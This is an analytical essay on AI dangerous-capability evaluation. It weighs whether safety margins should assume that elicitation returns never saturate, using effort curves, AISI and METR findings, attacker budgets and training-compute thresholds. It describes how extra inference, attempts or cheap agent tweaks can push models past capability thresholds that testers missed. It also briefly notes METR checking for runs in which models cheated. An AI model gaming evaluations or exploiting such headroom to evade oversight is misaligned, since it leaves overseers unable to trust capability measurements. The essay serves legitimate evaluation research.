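# Should AI safety margins assume that elicitation returns never saturate?

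## Elicitation, headroom and safety margins

AI developers and some government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or guiding an amateur through the synthesis of a pathogen. Each test gives the model a series of tasks and produces a score. The developer compares the score with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which the developer's own policy or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. If the score is well below the threshold, the developer can argue that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm and so does not yet need the costly safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inability argument.

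That argument depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give. Testers can reword the prompt, supply tools such as a web browser, build a scaffold (software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts), fine-tune the model with a little extra training, or let it compute for longer. Any of these can raise a score a great deal. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who improved results on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, by up to 20 times through tool use, step-by-step reasoning and some other techniques. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". It reports that the evaluation organisation METR found that, on certain multi-step tasks,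 changing the elicitation moved results much more than changing the model version did.

A measured score is therefore a lower bound. Someone with more money, patience or skill than the testers may later get more out of the same model, so a developer who wants the release decision to hold up if that happens has to leave a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends this response to imperfect testing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, suggests a similar remedy for a narrower problem. Better training demonstrations might have raised a fine-tuned model's score further, and a sufficiently conservative threshold can allow for the difference.

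Developers also keep "safety buffers" to give themselves time to prepare safeguards while models improve. Shah and colleagues explain that because nobody can run evaluations constantly, developers choose a warning score that a model should reach some months, or some amount of additional training, before it reaches the threshold itself. An elicitation margin instead covers what further effort could extract from the model that the developer has already tested.

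### The effort curve

Let B be elicitation effort, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), money, attempts or expert time, and let S(B) be the score the model reaches with that effort. An effort curve plots S against B. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, builds its curves from long runs. It records the token count at which the model first reached its best score in each run, and averages over runs. One long run then gives a score for every smaller budget, provided the model would have worked in much the same way with less.

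Headroom is the part of the curve that the evaluation did not reach:

headroom = S(B_actor) − S(B_evaluation)

Here B_evaluation is what the testers spent and B_actor is what a motivated actor might spend later. The testers know S(B_evaluation), because they measured it. They have to estimate S(B_actor), and for that they need some assumption about the shape of the curve. A common one is log-linear:

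S(B) = a + b·log10(B)

If a model's score is a + b log₁₀(effort), each tenfold increase in effort adds b points. Suppose that a is −20 and b is 10, with the score in percentage points and effort in tokens. The model scores 40% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 60% at 100 million. If the threshold is 55% and the evaluation stops at 10 million tokens, the model passes with a score of 50%. An actor who uses ten times as many tokens gets a score of 60%, which is above the threshold.

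Under this formula, headroom equals b·log10(B_actor / B_evaluation). The constant a cancels out, so only the ratio of the two budgets matters. With b = 10, a tenfold budget advantage gives 10 points of headroom and a thousandfold advantage gives 30. The five-point gap in the example therefore protects against an actor with up to about 3.2 times the testers' budget (10^(5/10)).

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that a logarithmic effort axis makes an unimpressive relationship look like healthy progress, since each equal step up takes ten times as much effort as the one before. Extending a straight line on such a chart assumes only that each tenfold increase in effort will keep producing the same gain, which already means that returns per token fall steeply.

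Elicitation returns may plateau, so that further effort adds little or nothing. If the model in the example scores 50% at 10 million tokens and levels off at 52%, its headroom is two points however much effort the actor makes, and it never reaches the threshold. It would then not need the stronger safeguards required for a model with the same measured score that keeps improving until it reaches the threshold.

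Deciding whether a curve has flattened requires a convention. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log10(2) to get points per tenfold increase, and call the remaining growth weak if the result is below one point. A model that gains less than about 0.3 points from the last doubling therefore counts as having levelled off. (The log-linear model above would gain three.) They also warn that the evaluation's own rules can flatten the curve. If a turn limit or timeout ends the runs, the score stops rising because the model was cut off, and a tester could mistake this for the limit of its ability. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is budget-censored, which means it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

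### What "never saturates" can mean

The claim that elicitation returns never saturate can mean two things. The modest version is that returns continue up to the largest budget any relevant actor could spend, and the sweeping version is that they continue without limit.

The claim that returns never saturate is false for a success rate, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The line in the example reaches 100% at a trillion tokens, and at ten trillion it would predict that the model solves 110% of its tasks. The gain from each further tenfold increase must therefore eventually shrink towards zero. Forethought shows this pattern in experiments where researchers ran a model on the same problems up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. The results look close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis when the model solves between about 20% and 80% of problems, but they form an S-curve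 over a wider range.

Every success rate eventually levels off, since none can exceed 100%. But a model that scored 50% could still gain up to 50 points, and the threshold may lie anywhere in that range. A developer may therefore still have good reason to fear that the model's success rate will cross the threshold before it levels off.

Other scales have no maximum. One widely used example is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On this scale, each tenfold increase in elicitation effort could in principle add another hour indefinitely. Whether any real model behaves that way has to be measured, and a test suite whose longest task takes a week cannot measure anything beyond that.

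The same data can show a plateau on one scale but not on another. A success rate p can be rewritten as −log10(1 − p), which counts the nines in the model's reliability, so 90% becomes 1, 99% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3, with no upper bound. A rise from 90% to 99% is a gain of nine percentage points on a scale close to its 100% limit, but it is a doubling on the logarithmic scale. This difference matters in practice when an attack takes many steps. If twenty steps must all succeed and they fail independently, 90% reliability per step gives about a 12% chance of completing the attack, and 99% gives about 82%.

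Shah and colleagues write that "there will always be some way of improving" a model's performance at a task. Taken alone, this leaves the size of the improvement open. Performance could climb steadily, or the gains could be too small to affect any decision.

### Kinds of effort

So far B has been a single quantity, but an actor can apply effort in several ways, and these behave differently. The simplest is to run the model for longer on one attempt, so that it can check and revise its work. The actor can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best, provided there is some way to identify it. A better scaffold lets the model do more with each token. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and may raise or steepen the entire curve that testers measured beforehand.

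OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows several of these applied to one model. It announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The last step changed the selection method as well as the number of attempts, so the three scores do not isolate the effect of more attempts.

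OpenAI also gave a version of o1 further training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 solutions per problem. It scored 213 points when software chose which candidate programs to submit, and would have averaged 156 if they had been chosen at random. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the gold-medal mark, without any selection strategy. An evaluator who had tested only at 50 submissions would have missed this increase. A real attacker might not be able to make use of 10,000 attempts, because the contest's graders identified the correct program and many real targets provide no similar check.

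McFadyen and colleagues compared longer runs with parallel attempts by giving the same total token budget either to one run or to ten shorter ones. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, though the FrontierMath comparison used only twelve problems.

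Their most instructive case for safety margins is HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. For all six models tested, the curve over longer runs flattened before 16,000 tokens, and a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. Yet splitting the full budget among ten runs raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. Some of that contrast may come from scoring, because the success rate depends on a pass mark, while the curve used graded scores. Even so, a tester who saw only the flat curve would have had no reason to expect the gain.

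A curve over one kind of effort therefore gives no direct information about the others. A margin has to cover the best score an actor could reach for a total cost B with any mixture of longer runs, extra attempts, better scaffolds and fine-tuning. Every measured curve lies on or below the curve of these best scores, and can go flat while that curve keeps rising. McFadyen and colleagues used one general-purpose scaffold throughout, so they describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

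### Where the question came from

The worry predates reasoning models. In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They sorted the techniques into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare gains on unrelated benchmarks, they introduced the compute-equivalent gain, C′/C, where C is the computation used to train a model and C′ is the training computation an unimproved model would have needed to match that model with the technique applied. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat a model trained with about 20 times as much computation. The fine-tuning took about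 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, some above 20, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as training. These numbers are rough, because the survey included no new experiments and, as Davidson and colleagues caution, the published results it relied on may favour benchmarks on which a technique does especially well. But their conclusion for safety didn't depend on exact numbers. They argued that if cheap improvements keep arriving after release, developers should treat a dangerous-capability score as a lower bound and act before the model reaches the level that worries them. Their example of such a buffer was a rule Anthropic had adopted that year, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated the threshold as met once the model passed half of the tasks.

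The review took no position on whether the gains have a ceiling. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns, but they lacked the data to test this. They proposed studying a possible ceiling as future work, because policymakers could use a known ceiling to judge how much more dangerous a model could become. When they assumed that performance rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation, they estimated that one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting was equivalent to 1.2 million times more training. They judged some estimates of this kind implausibly high, and took them as a sign that the linear assumption did not fit.

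In September 2024, OpenAI published a chart on which o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known puzzle benchmark for AI, described the relationship as exponentially more compute for a linear gain in accuracy, and noted that many people were asking how far it would scale. Readers could not tell from the chart, and Forethought observed that its compute axis had no numbers.

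*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay from January 2025, treated the trend as likely to continue and examined its consequences. In a comment on the essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that search at inference time raises a score immediately but "asymptotes hard", after which only a smarter model helps. He argued that if search alone were enough, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s. His evidence came largely from board games, where the scaling curves were better known than for language models.

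A developer can set a safety margin in three main ways. The first is to assume that returns continue and extend the measured trend to untested budgets. The second is to estimate from the measured points where the curve will level off, and size the margin to that ceiling. The third is to cover the headroom only up to the budget a realistic attacker could spend, whatever the curve does beyond it.

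## The case for assuming that returns continue

The argument for extending the measured trend to untested budgets has three premises. Evaluators spend much less on a model than a serious attacker could. Recent models keep improving up to the largest budgets tested. And when performance does level off, the cause may be the test rather than the model. So a developer who claims that a model's performance has a ceiling should have to demonstrate it, and until then the safety margin should allow for further gains at larger budgets.

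Few writers defend all of this. Those who provide the best evidence mostly ask only for a forecast of performance at high budgets, with its uncertainty stated.

### How much less evaluators spend

In *RL for LLMs* (2026), a lecture for a Stanford course, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown puts the typical budget of a safety evaluation below $100. He says a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million on inference, which is at least 100,000 times as much, or five tenfold increases.

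Brown's slides give no source for either figure, and some evaluations cost far more than $100. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) puts the cost of one attempt at roughly $3,000 to $5,000, with a cap of 100 million tokens. Even compared with $5,000, the state actor's spending is 2,000 times higher. The evaluator also has to pay for many attempts to estimate how often a rare success occurs, while an attacker may need only one.

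Evaluators are short of both time and money. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers said they were getting far less time to study new models while the cost of computation was soaring.

Some buyers already pay sums approaching Brown's for a single attack tool. According to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, code that exploits an unknown flaw in a web browser can cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. These prices show how much success can be worth, though they don't show that anyone would spend as much on running a model.

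An attacker can also gain a lot by spending a small sum on modifying an agent instead of on more tokens. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes how an adversary could improve a cyberattack agent with eight GPU-hours, for about $36. An evaluator who tests the agent only as supplied would miss that improvement, however many tokens the test allowed.

### What AISI and Irregular measured

Until recently, evaluators had good reason to use small token budgets. Many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks, so extra tokens mostly added cost. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was no longer true of the newest models, at least for cybersecurity.

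AISI did this work with Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' cyber capabilities. Each ran a subset of its own private tasks on models released before November 2025 and models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, AISI added a compaction tool that let models keep track of more of their earlier work, and Irregular did something similar.

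Success rates rose with token budget for both groups of models, and the newer ones gained more. They benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which is the log-linear pattern. To show how this could affect a safety decision, AISI gave the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points from a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 18 points per tenfold increase. A gain of that size could easily carry a model across a capability threshold.

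The long runs were fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Most of the expense of a full evaluation comes from running many tasks several times each. An evaluator can therefore usually afford a much larger budget for at least some attempts on tasks like these.

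The study has limits that matter for anyone who wants to build a margin on it:

- It covered only cyber tasks. AISI itself points to results from METR suggesting that continued gains at high token budgets may not hold for all software engineering.
- The samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the rates precisely. AISI warns that its curves and plateaus could shift with more data.
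- AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. Comparisons between models using the same type of scaffold suggest that the ability to exploit a long run depends on the model.

Of these, the small samples are the hardest to extrapolate from. With few attempts, a slightly bent curve can look straight, and the bend makes a large difference after several tenfold increases.

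The two organisations also calculated the expected cost per success, which Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines as the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. As the budget per attempt grew, this cost fell and then rose. At first a larger budget turns failures into successes, but later it mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong.

The success rate can rise even when the cost per success rises too. Suppose that 100 attempts cost $500 and produce 10 successes, and that spending $1,500 on the same number of attempts produces 15. The model succeeds 50% more often, but each success costs $100 instead of $50. An attacker with many interchangeable targets would prefer the smaller budget, but one who needs to get into a particular network might pay for the larger one.

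In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up to the March results, the latest models scored still higher on the cyber tasks at budgets above 100 million tokens. The follow-up also estimates an 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that horizon from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models.

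These results support the premise that recent models keep gaining at the largest budgets tested, but only for cybersecurity and similar work. Those budgets are also far below Brown's $10 million. At $60 per 50 million tokens, the high end of AISI's range, $10 million buys about 8 trillion tokens, more than 80,000 times the 100 million at which AISI saw further gains. Assuming that returns continue up to a state actor's budget is therefore mostly extrapolation.

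### When the test flattens the curve

A flat curve is weak evidence of a ceiling if the evaluation's own limits would have flattened it anyway. McFadyen and colleagues warn about turn limits and timeouts, and a spending cap can have the same effect. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs and calculated what each would have scored under a smaller budget. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, the larger budgets added almost nothing on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. But the original runs had a low spending cap, so they included hardly any high-budget work to measure. The paper cautions against reading the result as evidence that the model cannot scale.

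The choice of tasks can flatten a curve too. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any model needed to solve a task with the time the task would take a skilled person, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ≈ k·T^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here T is the human time and k is a constant. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that *The Last Ones*, one of its cyber ranges, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

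This helps explain the log-linear pattern. Suppose the tasks in a test suite are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, with as many between one and two hours as between two and four. Each doubling of the budget then brings an equal share of tasks within reach, so the success rate rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the budget. Once the budget covers the longest task, the line goes flat because the suite contains nothing harder. The model might have solved longer tasks if the evaluators had included any.

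If the spread of task lengths produces the straight line, its slope depends on which tasks the evaluators chose and may not apply to a real attack, so anyone extrapolating from it should be cautious. AISI adds that individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend and that the time a human takes is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

A plateau may also be specific to one technique. Brown's lecture gives the example of Minerva, an early language model for mathematics. Majority voting, which takes the most common of many sampled answers, raised its score on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but adding more answers stopped helping before 100 samples. A ceiling fitted to those results would have held for majority voting but not for inference compute in general. Brown notes that OpenAI's o1 later worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and a model that won gold at the International Mathematical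 Olympiad for hours, while today's scaffolds run for days or weeks.

That history supports the argument less than it seems to, because each improvement came with a new model, whereas a safety margin concerns the model already tested. Minerva's successors show that later models can exceed apparent limits, which is a reason to test each new model afresh, but they do not show that better elicitation would have improved Minerva's own results much.

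Some plateaus probably do reflect the model or the task. The older models in the joint study gained less than the newer ones, even with very large budgets. The early flattening on HealthBench may be another example. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. Many cyberattacks give clear feedback, so this explanation gives little reason to expect a plateau there.

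### Who has to prove a ceiling

Suppose a model's score is still rising at 50 million tokens. It might level off at 60 million or keep rising until 10 billion tokens, and both possibilities fit the scores measured so far equally well. Somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision depends on which possibility is the default assumption.

There are good reasons to make the developer prove that a ceiling exists. The developer argues that the model is incapable of serious harm, and a ceiling is part of that argument. It also has the model and can pay for longer runs if it thinks they would settle the matter. If it is wrong, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision.

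Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes how much a developer could prove in terms of an evaluation's "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. A test that finds no harmful behavior can be strong evidence if the harm would otherwise be common enough. For example, if a model succeeded at an attack 5% of the time, the chance of seeing 100 failures in a row would be about 0.6%, so that result would be good evidence against a 5% rate. But if it succeeded once in a thousand attempts, the chance would be about 90%, and the same result would be almost no evidence against that rate.

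Setting a safety margin from these results is also difficult because all 100 attempts ran at the evaluator's budget. They are evidence about the success rate at a much larger budget only if the evaluator assumes something about how the two rates are related, and the parties dispute that relationship.

One weakness of the burden-of-proof argument is that extending the line also makes a claim about untested budgets. A straight line on a logarithmic axis is a specific prediction, and it must eventually fail for a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. The argument therefore justifies refusing credit for a ceiling that nobody has demonstrated, but it does not establish that the next tenfold increase will add as many points as the last one. Anyone who adopts the log-linear rule on these grounds should describe it as a cautious convention.

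A fair burden of proof must also be one that a developer can meet. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it wants to define by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped rising with more compute. A regulator could accept a ceiling once that difficulty had stayed flat over, say, a further tenfold increase in compute, provided the tests allowed generous turn limits and included harder tasks. Without some such standard, no evidence could ever be enough to set aside the default.

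### Brown's call for projection

Brown is probably the most prominent advocate of taking large budgets seriously. In a June 2026 essay, he described the plateau as "very far out" and suggested that it may disappear. He also wrote that a state actor could spend over $10 million on a single task. He recommends that evaluators project from cheap runs to expensive ones and state how uncertain the projection is, rather than assume unlimited returns.

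He argues in his lecture that if a model can work on something for months, the only way to be sure what it will do after a month is to run it for a month. Evaluators cannot do that for every model before release, so they have to estimate the result from shorter runs.

A projection from measured scores can show little further gain, a result that is excluded if evaluators assume by default that returns never flatten. Suppose two models both score 30% with $100 of inference, but the last tenfold increase in budget added 10 points to the first model's score and one point to the second's. Simple projections to $10 million give 80% for the first and 35% for the second, both with wide margins of error. An evaluator who assumed that returns never flatten would dismiss the second model's small gain as an artifact of the test, and might assign it 80% as well.

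In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Brown asks for preparedness frameworks that account for "realistic high-compute use". (Test-time compute is another name for inference compute.) The word "realistic" implies a limit on the budgets that matter, so Brown's proposal overlaps with the view that a margin should stop at what an attacker could spend.

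Others have made similar requests. McFadyen and colleagues cite Tommaso Cerruti's May 2026 article, *Safety evals should project test-time compute*, when they recommend reporting capability over a range of budgets, especially where the concern is what well-resourced actors could achieve. AISI wants methods for estimating long-run performance from shorter, cheaper runs, and suggests extrapolating from the measured curves. It also calls knowing where capability plateaus "crucial", which suggests that it does not assume that returns continue indefinitely.

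### The margin that follows

Under the log-linear assumption, the safety margin must be b points for each factor of ten by which the attacker's budget exceeds the evaluator's. With Brown's figures of $100 for the evaluator and $10 million for the attacker, the margin is 5b, or 50 points if b is 10. A model facing a threshold of 55% would then have to score below 5% in the evaluation to pass.

The margin grows with the logarithm of the attacker's assumed budget, so raising that budget from $10 million to $20 million adds only three points. The slope, b, matters much more. The margin is 40 points if b is 8, 60 if b is 12, and 90 if b is 18, the number of points per tenfold increase implied by AISI's example. Hardly any model could satisfy a 90-point margin, and critics object that every model would eventually fail under this approach.

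Spending more on the evaluation does not by itself make the test easier to pass. If the log-linear rule holds exactly, a tenfold larger evaluation budget reduces the margin by b points but raises the measured score by the same amount, so the predicted score at the attacker's budget doesn't change. The prediction does become more trustworthy because the extrapolation is shorter, and the evaluator may discover that the curve has started to bend.

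The margin also has to grow after release if computation becomes cheaper. Each tenfold fall in the price of tokens lets an attacker with a fixed budget buy ten times as many, which adds another b points. Brown expects a larger change across the field, suggesting that capabilities that cost $1 million today might cost $100 next year.

On a scale without a maximum, even a logarithmic margin may be too small. AISI's time horizon rose sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14, when tokens increased twentyfold. If another twentyfold increase also multiplied the horizon by seven, it would reach about 98 hours. Under a log-linear rule, it would rise by only 12 hours, to 26. Two data points are far too few to choose between those rules.

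Under either rule, the evaluator still has to specify the attacker's budget. The logarithm grows slowly but without limit, so an evaluator who assumes endless returns and an unlimited budget cannot calculate a finite margin.

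## The case for using a fitted plateau

An evaluator who does not want to assume endless returns can let the measurements set the margin. The evaluator gives the model larger and larger budgets until the gains fade, then estimates a ceiling, S_max, that further effort is unlikely to lift the score above. The margin has to cover only the distance from the measured score to that ceiling, plus an allowance for error in the estimate:

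margin = S_max − S(B_evaluation) + error allowance

The earlier model scores 50% and levels off at 52%. Adding an error allowance of two points gives a margin of four points, so the model passes under a 55% threshold. It would fail with the 50-point margin that the log-linear rule gave for Brown's state actor.

An evaluator who uses a fitted plateau doesn't need to estimate the attacker's budget, which is one of the hardest estimates to make. Once the curve has flattened, it hardly matters whether the attacker spends $10,000 or $10 million. A fitted ceiling is also easy to refute, since a score of 58% in a longer evaluation would show that a ceiling of 52% was wrong. The assumption that returns never end is harder to refute, because someone who holds it can explain away any flat curve by blaming the budget or the scaffold.

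Curves often flatten, as HealthBench and Minerva's majority voting showed. But few people propose setting a safety margin from the flattening alone, and much of the evidence for doing so comes from research done for other purposes.

### When every model fails

The sharpest objection to the unbounded default concerns what happens when evaluators apply it consistently. If a model gains b points per tenfold increase, and b is above zero, it reaches any threshold T at some finite budget:

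B* = B_evaluation · 10^((T − S(B_evaluation)) / b)

Suppose the threshold is a score of 55%. Model A scores 40% and gains five points per tenfold increase in budget, so it crosses at 1,000 times the evaluation budget. Model B scores 20% and gains one point per tenfold increase, so it crosses at 10^35 times the evaluation budget, which nobody could ever reach. An evaluator who assumes no limit on effort must fail both, along with every other model that improves at all with more budget, so the verdict doesn't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

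Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 100% as n grows for any p above zero. With a reliable way to check the results, even a program that typed at random would eventually find a working exploit.

METR quotes a version of this point from Kapoor and colleagues' *AI Agents That Matter* (2025), which says there is "seemingly no limit" to the inference compute that can raise accuracy. One of the paper's examples is AlphaCode, a system that writes programs. It solved almost nothing on the first try, over 15% of problems with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Between 1,000 and a million retries, that is a gain of roughly five points per tenfold increase. If the trend continued, AlphaCode would cross a 55% threshold after about 100 billion retries,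 but a regulator would learn little from that about the threat it posed.

A milder form of the problem already occurs. METR notes that AISI capped one set of runs at 2.5 million tokens because success rates were otherwise too high to calculate time horizons. A test that every model passes can't show which models are stronger.

A defender of the default can reply that real attackers have finite budgets. If the attacker can spend 100,000 times as much as the evaluator, Model A reaches 65% and fails, while Model B reaches 25% and passes. This restores the distinction between the two models, but which models pass then depends on the assumed budget, which someone has to justify.

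The reply also depends on measuring a separate slope for each model. Suppose an evaluator distrusts flat curves and gives every model the same slope of 10 points. This adds 50 points to every score, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold by 50 points and doesn't change how the models rank. If Model C scores 45% and has stopped improving, while Model A scores 40% and is still gaining, the evaluator will rate Model C as more dangerous, even though Model A would score higher at the attacker's budget. To rank models by headroom, the evaluator has to treat measured flattening as evidence, which is most of what the plateau's defenders want.

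Evaluators could also report how much it would cost to reach the threshold, instead of whether a model passes it. METR lists the expenditure needed to reach a fixed score among its possible metrics. On that measure Model A is clearly more worrying than Model B, and a model that levels off below the threshold cannot reach it at any cost. Ranking models this way requires no assumption about the attacker's budget, although a release decision still does.

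### How METR uses plateaus

A token limit that is too low would make a model's time horizon look shorter than it is, so METR set the limits in its original research on the measure high enough for success rates to level off.

The check is now a routine part of METR's evaluations. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Staff first choose and adjust a scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model cheated and check whether it had enough tokens.

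METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a case in which the check raised a doubt. The researcher compared two commercial coding scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with ReAct and Triframe, which METR had used before. Claude Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, regardless of scaffold. Since the commercial scaffolds might need more tokens, the researcher plotted each agent's score at every smaller budget, counting any run unfinished at that budget as a failure.

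A curve that levels off well before the token limit suggests that the budget was adequate. A sudden rise near the end suggests that the agent was running out of tokens and rushed to submit its work. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code showed no clear plateau, so METR reran the measurement with 32 million tokens rather than fit a ceiling to a curve that was still rising.

A score from the flat part of the curve is informative because another evaluator who spends twice as much should get nearly the same result. METR writes that if scores reliably level off at a fairly low expenditure, the score at a fixed budget is enough for most purposes. If they don't, METR suggests also reporting how much each further increase in spending adds to the score.

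The "score at practical plateau" is a model's score at the point where the slope of the curve of score against spending falls below some chosen value. METR notes that this is roughly the score at the highest reasonable level of spending, and that the measure is not well-defined if the curve never plateaus. Both points limit its use to safety evaluators. Choosing the slope requires a judgement about how much spending is reasonable, and the models that worry people most, those that keep improving as spending rises, have no plateau score.

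METR also notes that an agent told it has a week to work may plan differently from one told it has a day, so a plateau measured in long runs can depend on what the evaluator told the agent about its budget. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice. If it is large, a plateau measured with agents that did not know their budget may be lower than the one an attacker would find.

METR measures task length and has not proposed sizing safety margins from its plateaus. It does not fit a levelling-off curve to the growth of time horizons across successive models because, it warns, small differences in the data could yield "wildly different asymptotes". That trend is measured over release dates rather than effort, but fitting a ceiling to the rising part of an effort curve poses the same difficulty. The case for using a fitted plateau is therefore strongest when the evaluator has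 already seen the curve go flat.

### Plateaus in every release period

Plateaus also matter for proposals to regulate AI by the amount of computation used in training. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, has proposed an international agreement to ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer carries out. The ban would be much less effective if a permitted model could match a prohibited one by computing for longer.

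Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested whether that was likely. The analysis was a fellowship project published on the team's website and doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view. It used public results collected by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and training-compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The main charts cover four benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents.

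For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla grouped the runs by the half-year in which the model was released, sorted each group into eight bands by number of tokens used, equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. The curves for later models were higher, and on most benchmarks later models could use more tokens before their scores peaked. But in every period, returns diminished as token use rose, and scores eventually plateaued. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the best score.

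The ten best runs in one band may come from different models than the ten best in the next, so these curves don't track individual models as effort increases. If the models that use the most tokens are weaker, the averaged curve will flatten or fall even though each model would have improved with a larger budget. The plateaus therefore show what the available models achieved at different levels of token use, and give only indirect evidence of how much one model could improve.

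One comparison does hold the model fixed while varying reasoning effort. Ruiloba Portilla compared scores for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute. Both usually scored higher with more tokens, but they improved at different rates. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens, while on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. Each slope comes from only two effort settings, so the slopes can't show where either model would level off.

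Ruiloba Portilla's best-known estimate in the analysis is that using a tenth of the training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more. The estimate comes from the tokens needed to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude than 1.4. Either value fits an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of one to two orders.

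An exchange rate like this protects a compute threshold only if there is a plateau beyond which extra tokens no longer compensate for less training. If the rate held without limit, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^27 by using about 16,000 times as much inference (4.2 orders of magnitude). Brown's state actor outspends a typical evaluator by more than that. Ruiloba Portilla claims only that the evidence "slightly" undermines the worry about such a jump, and recommends that compute thresholds still allow for gains from inference.

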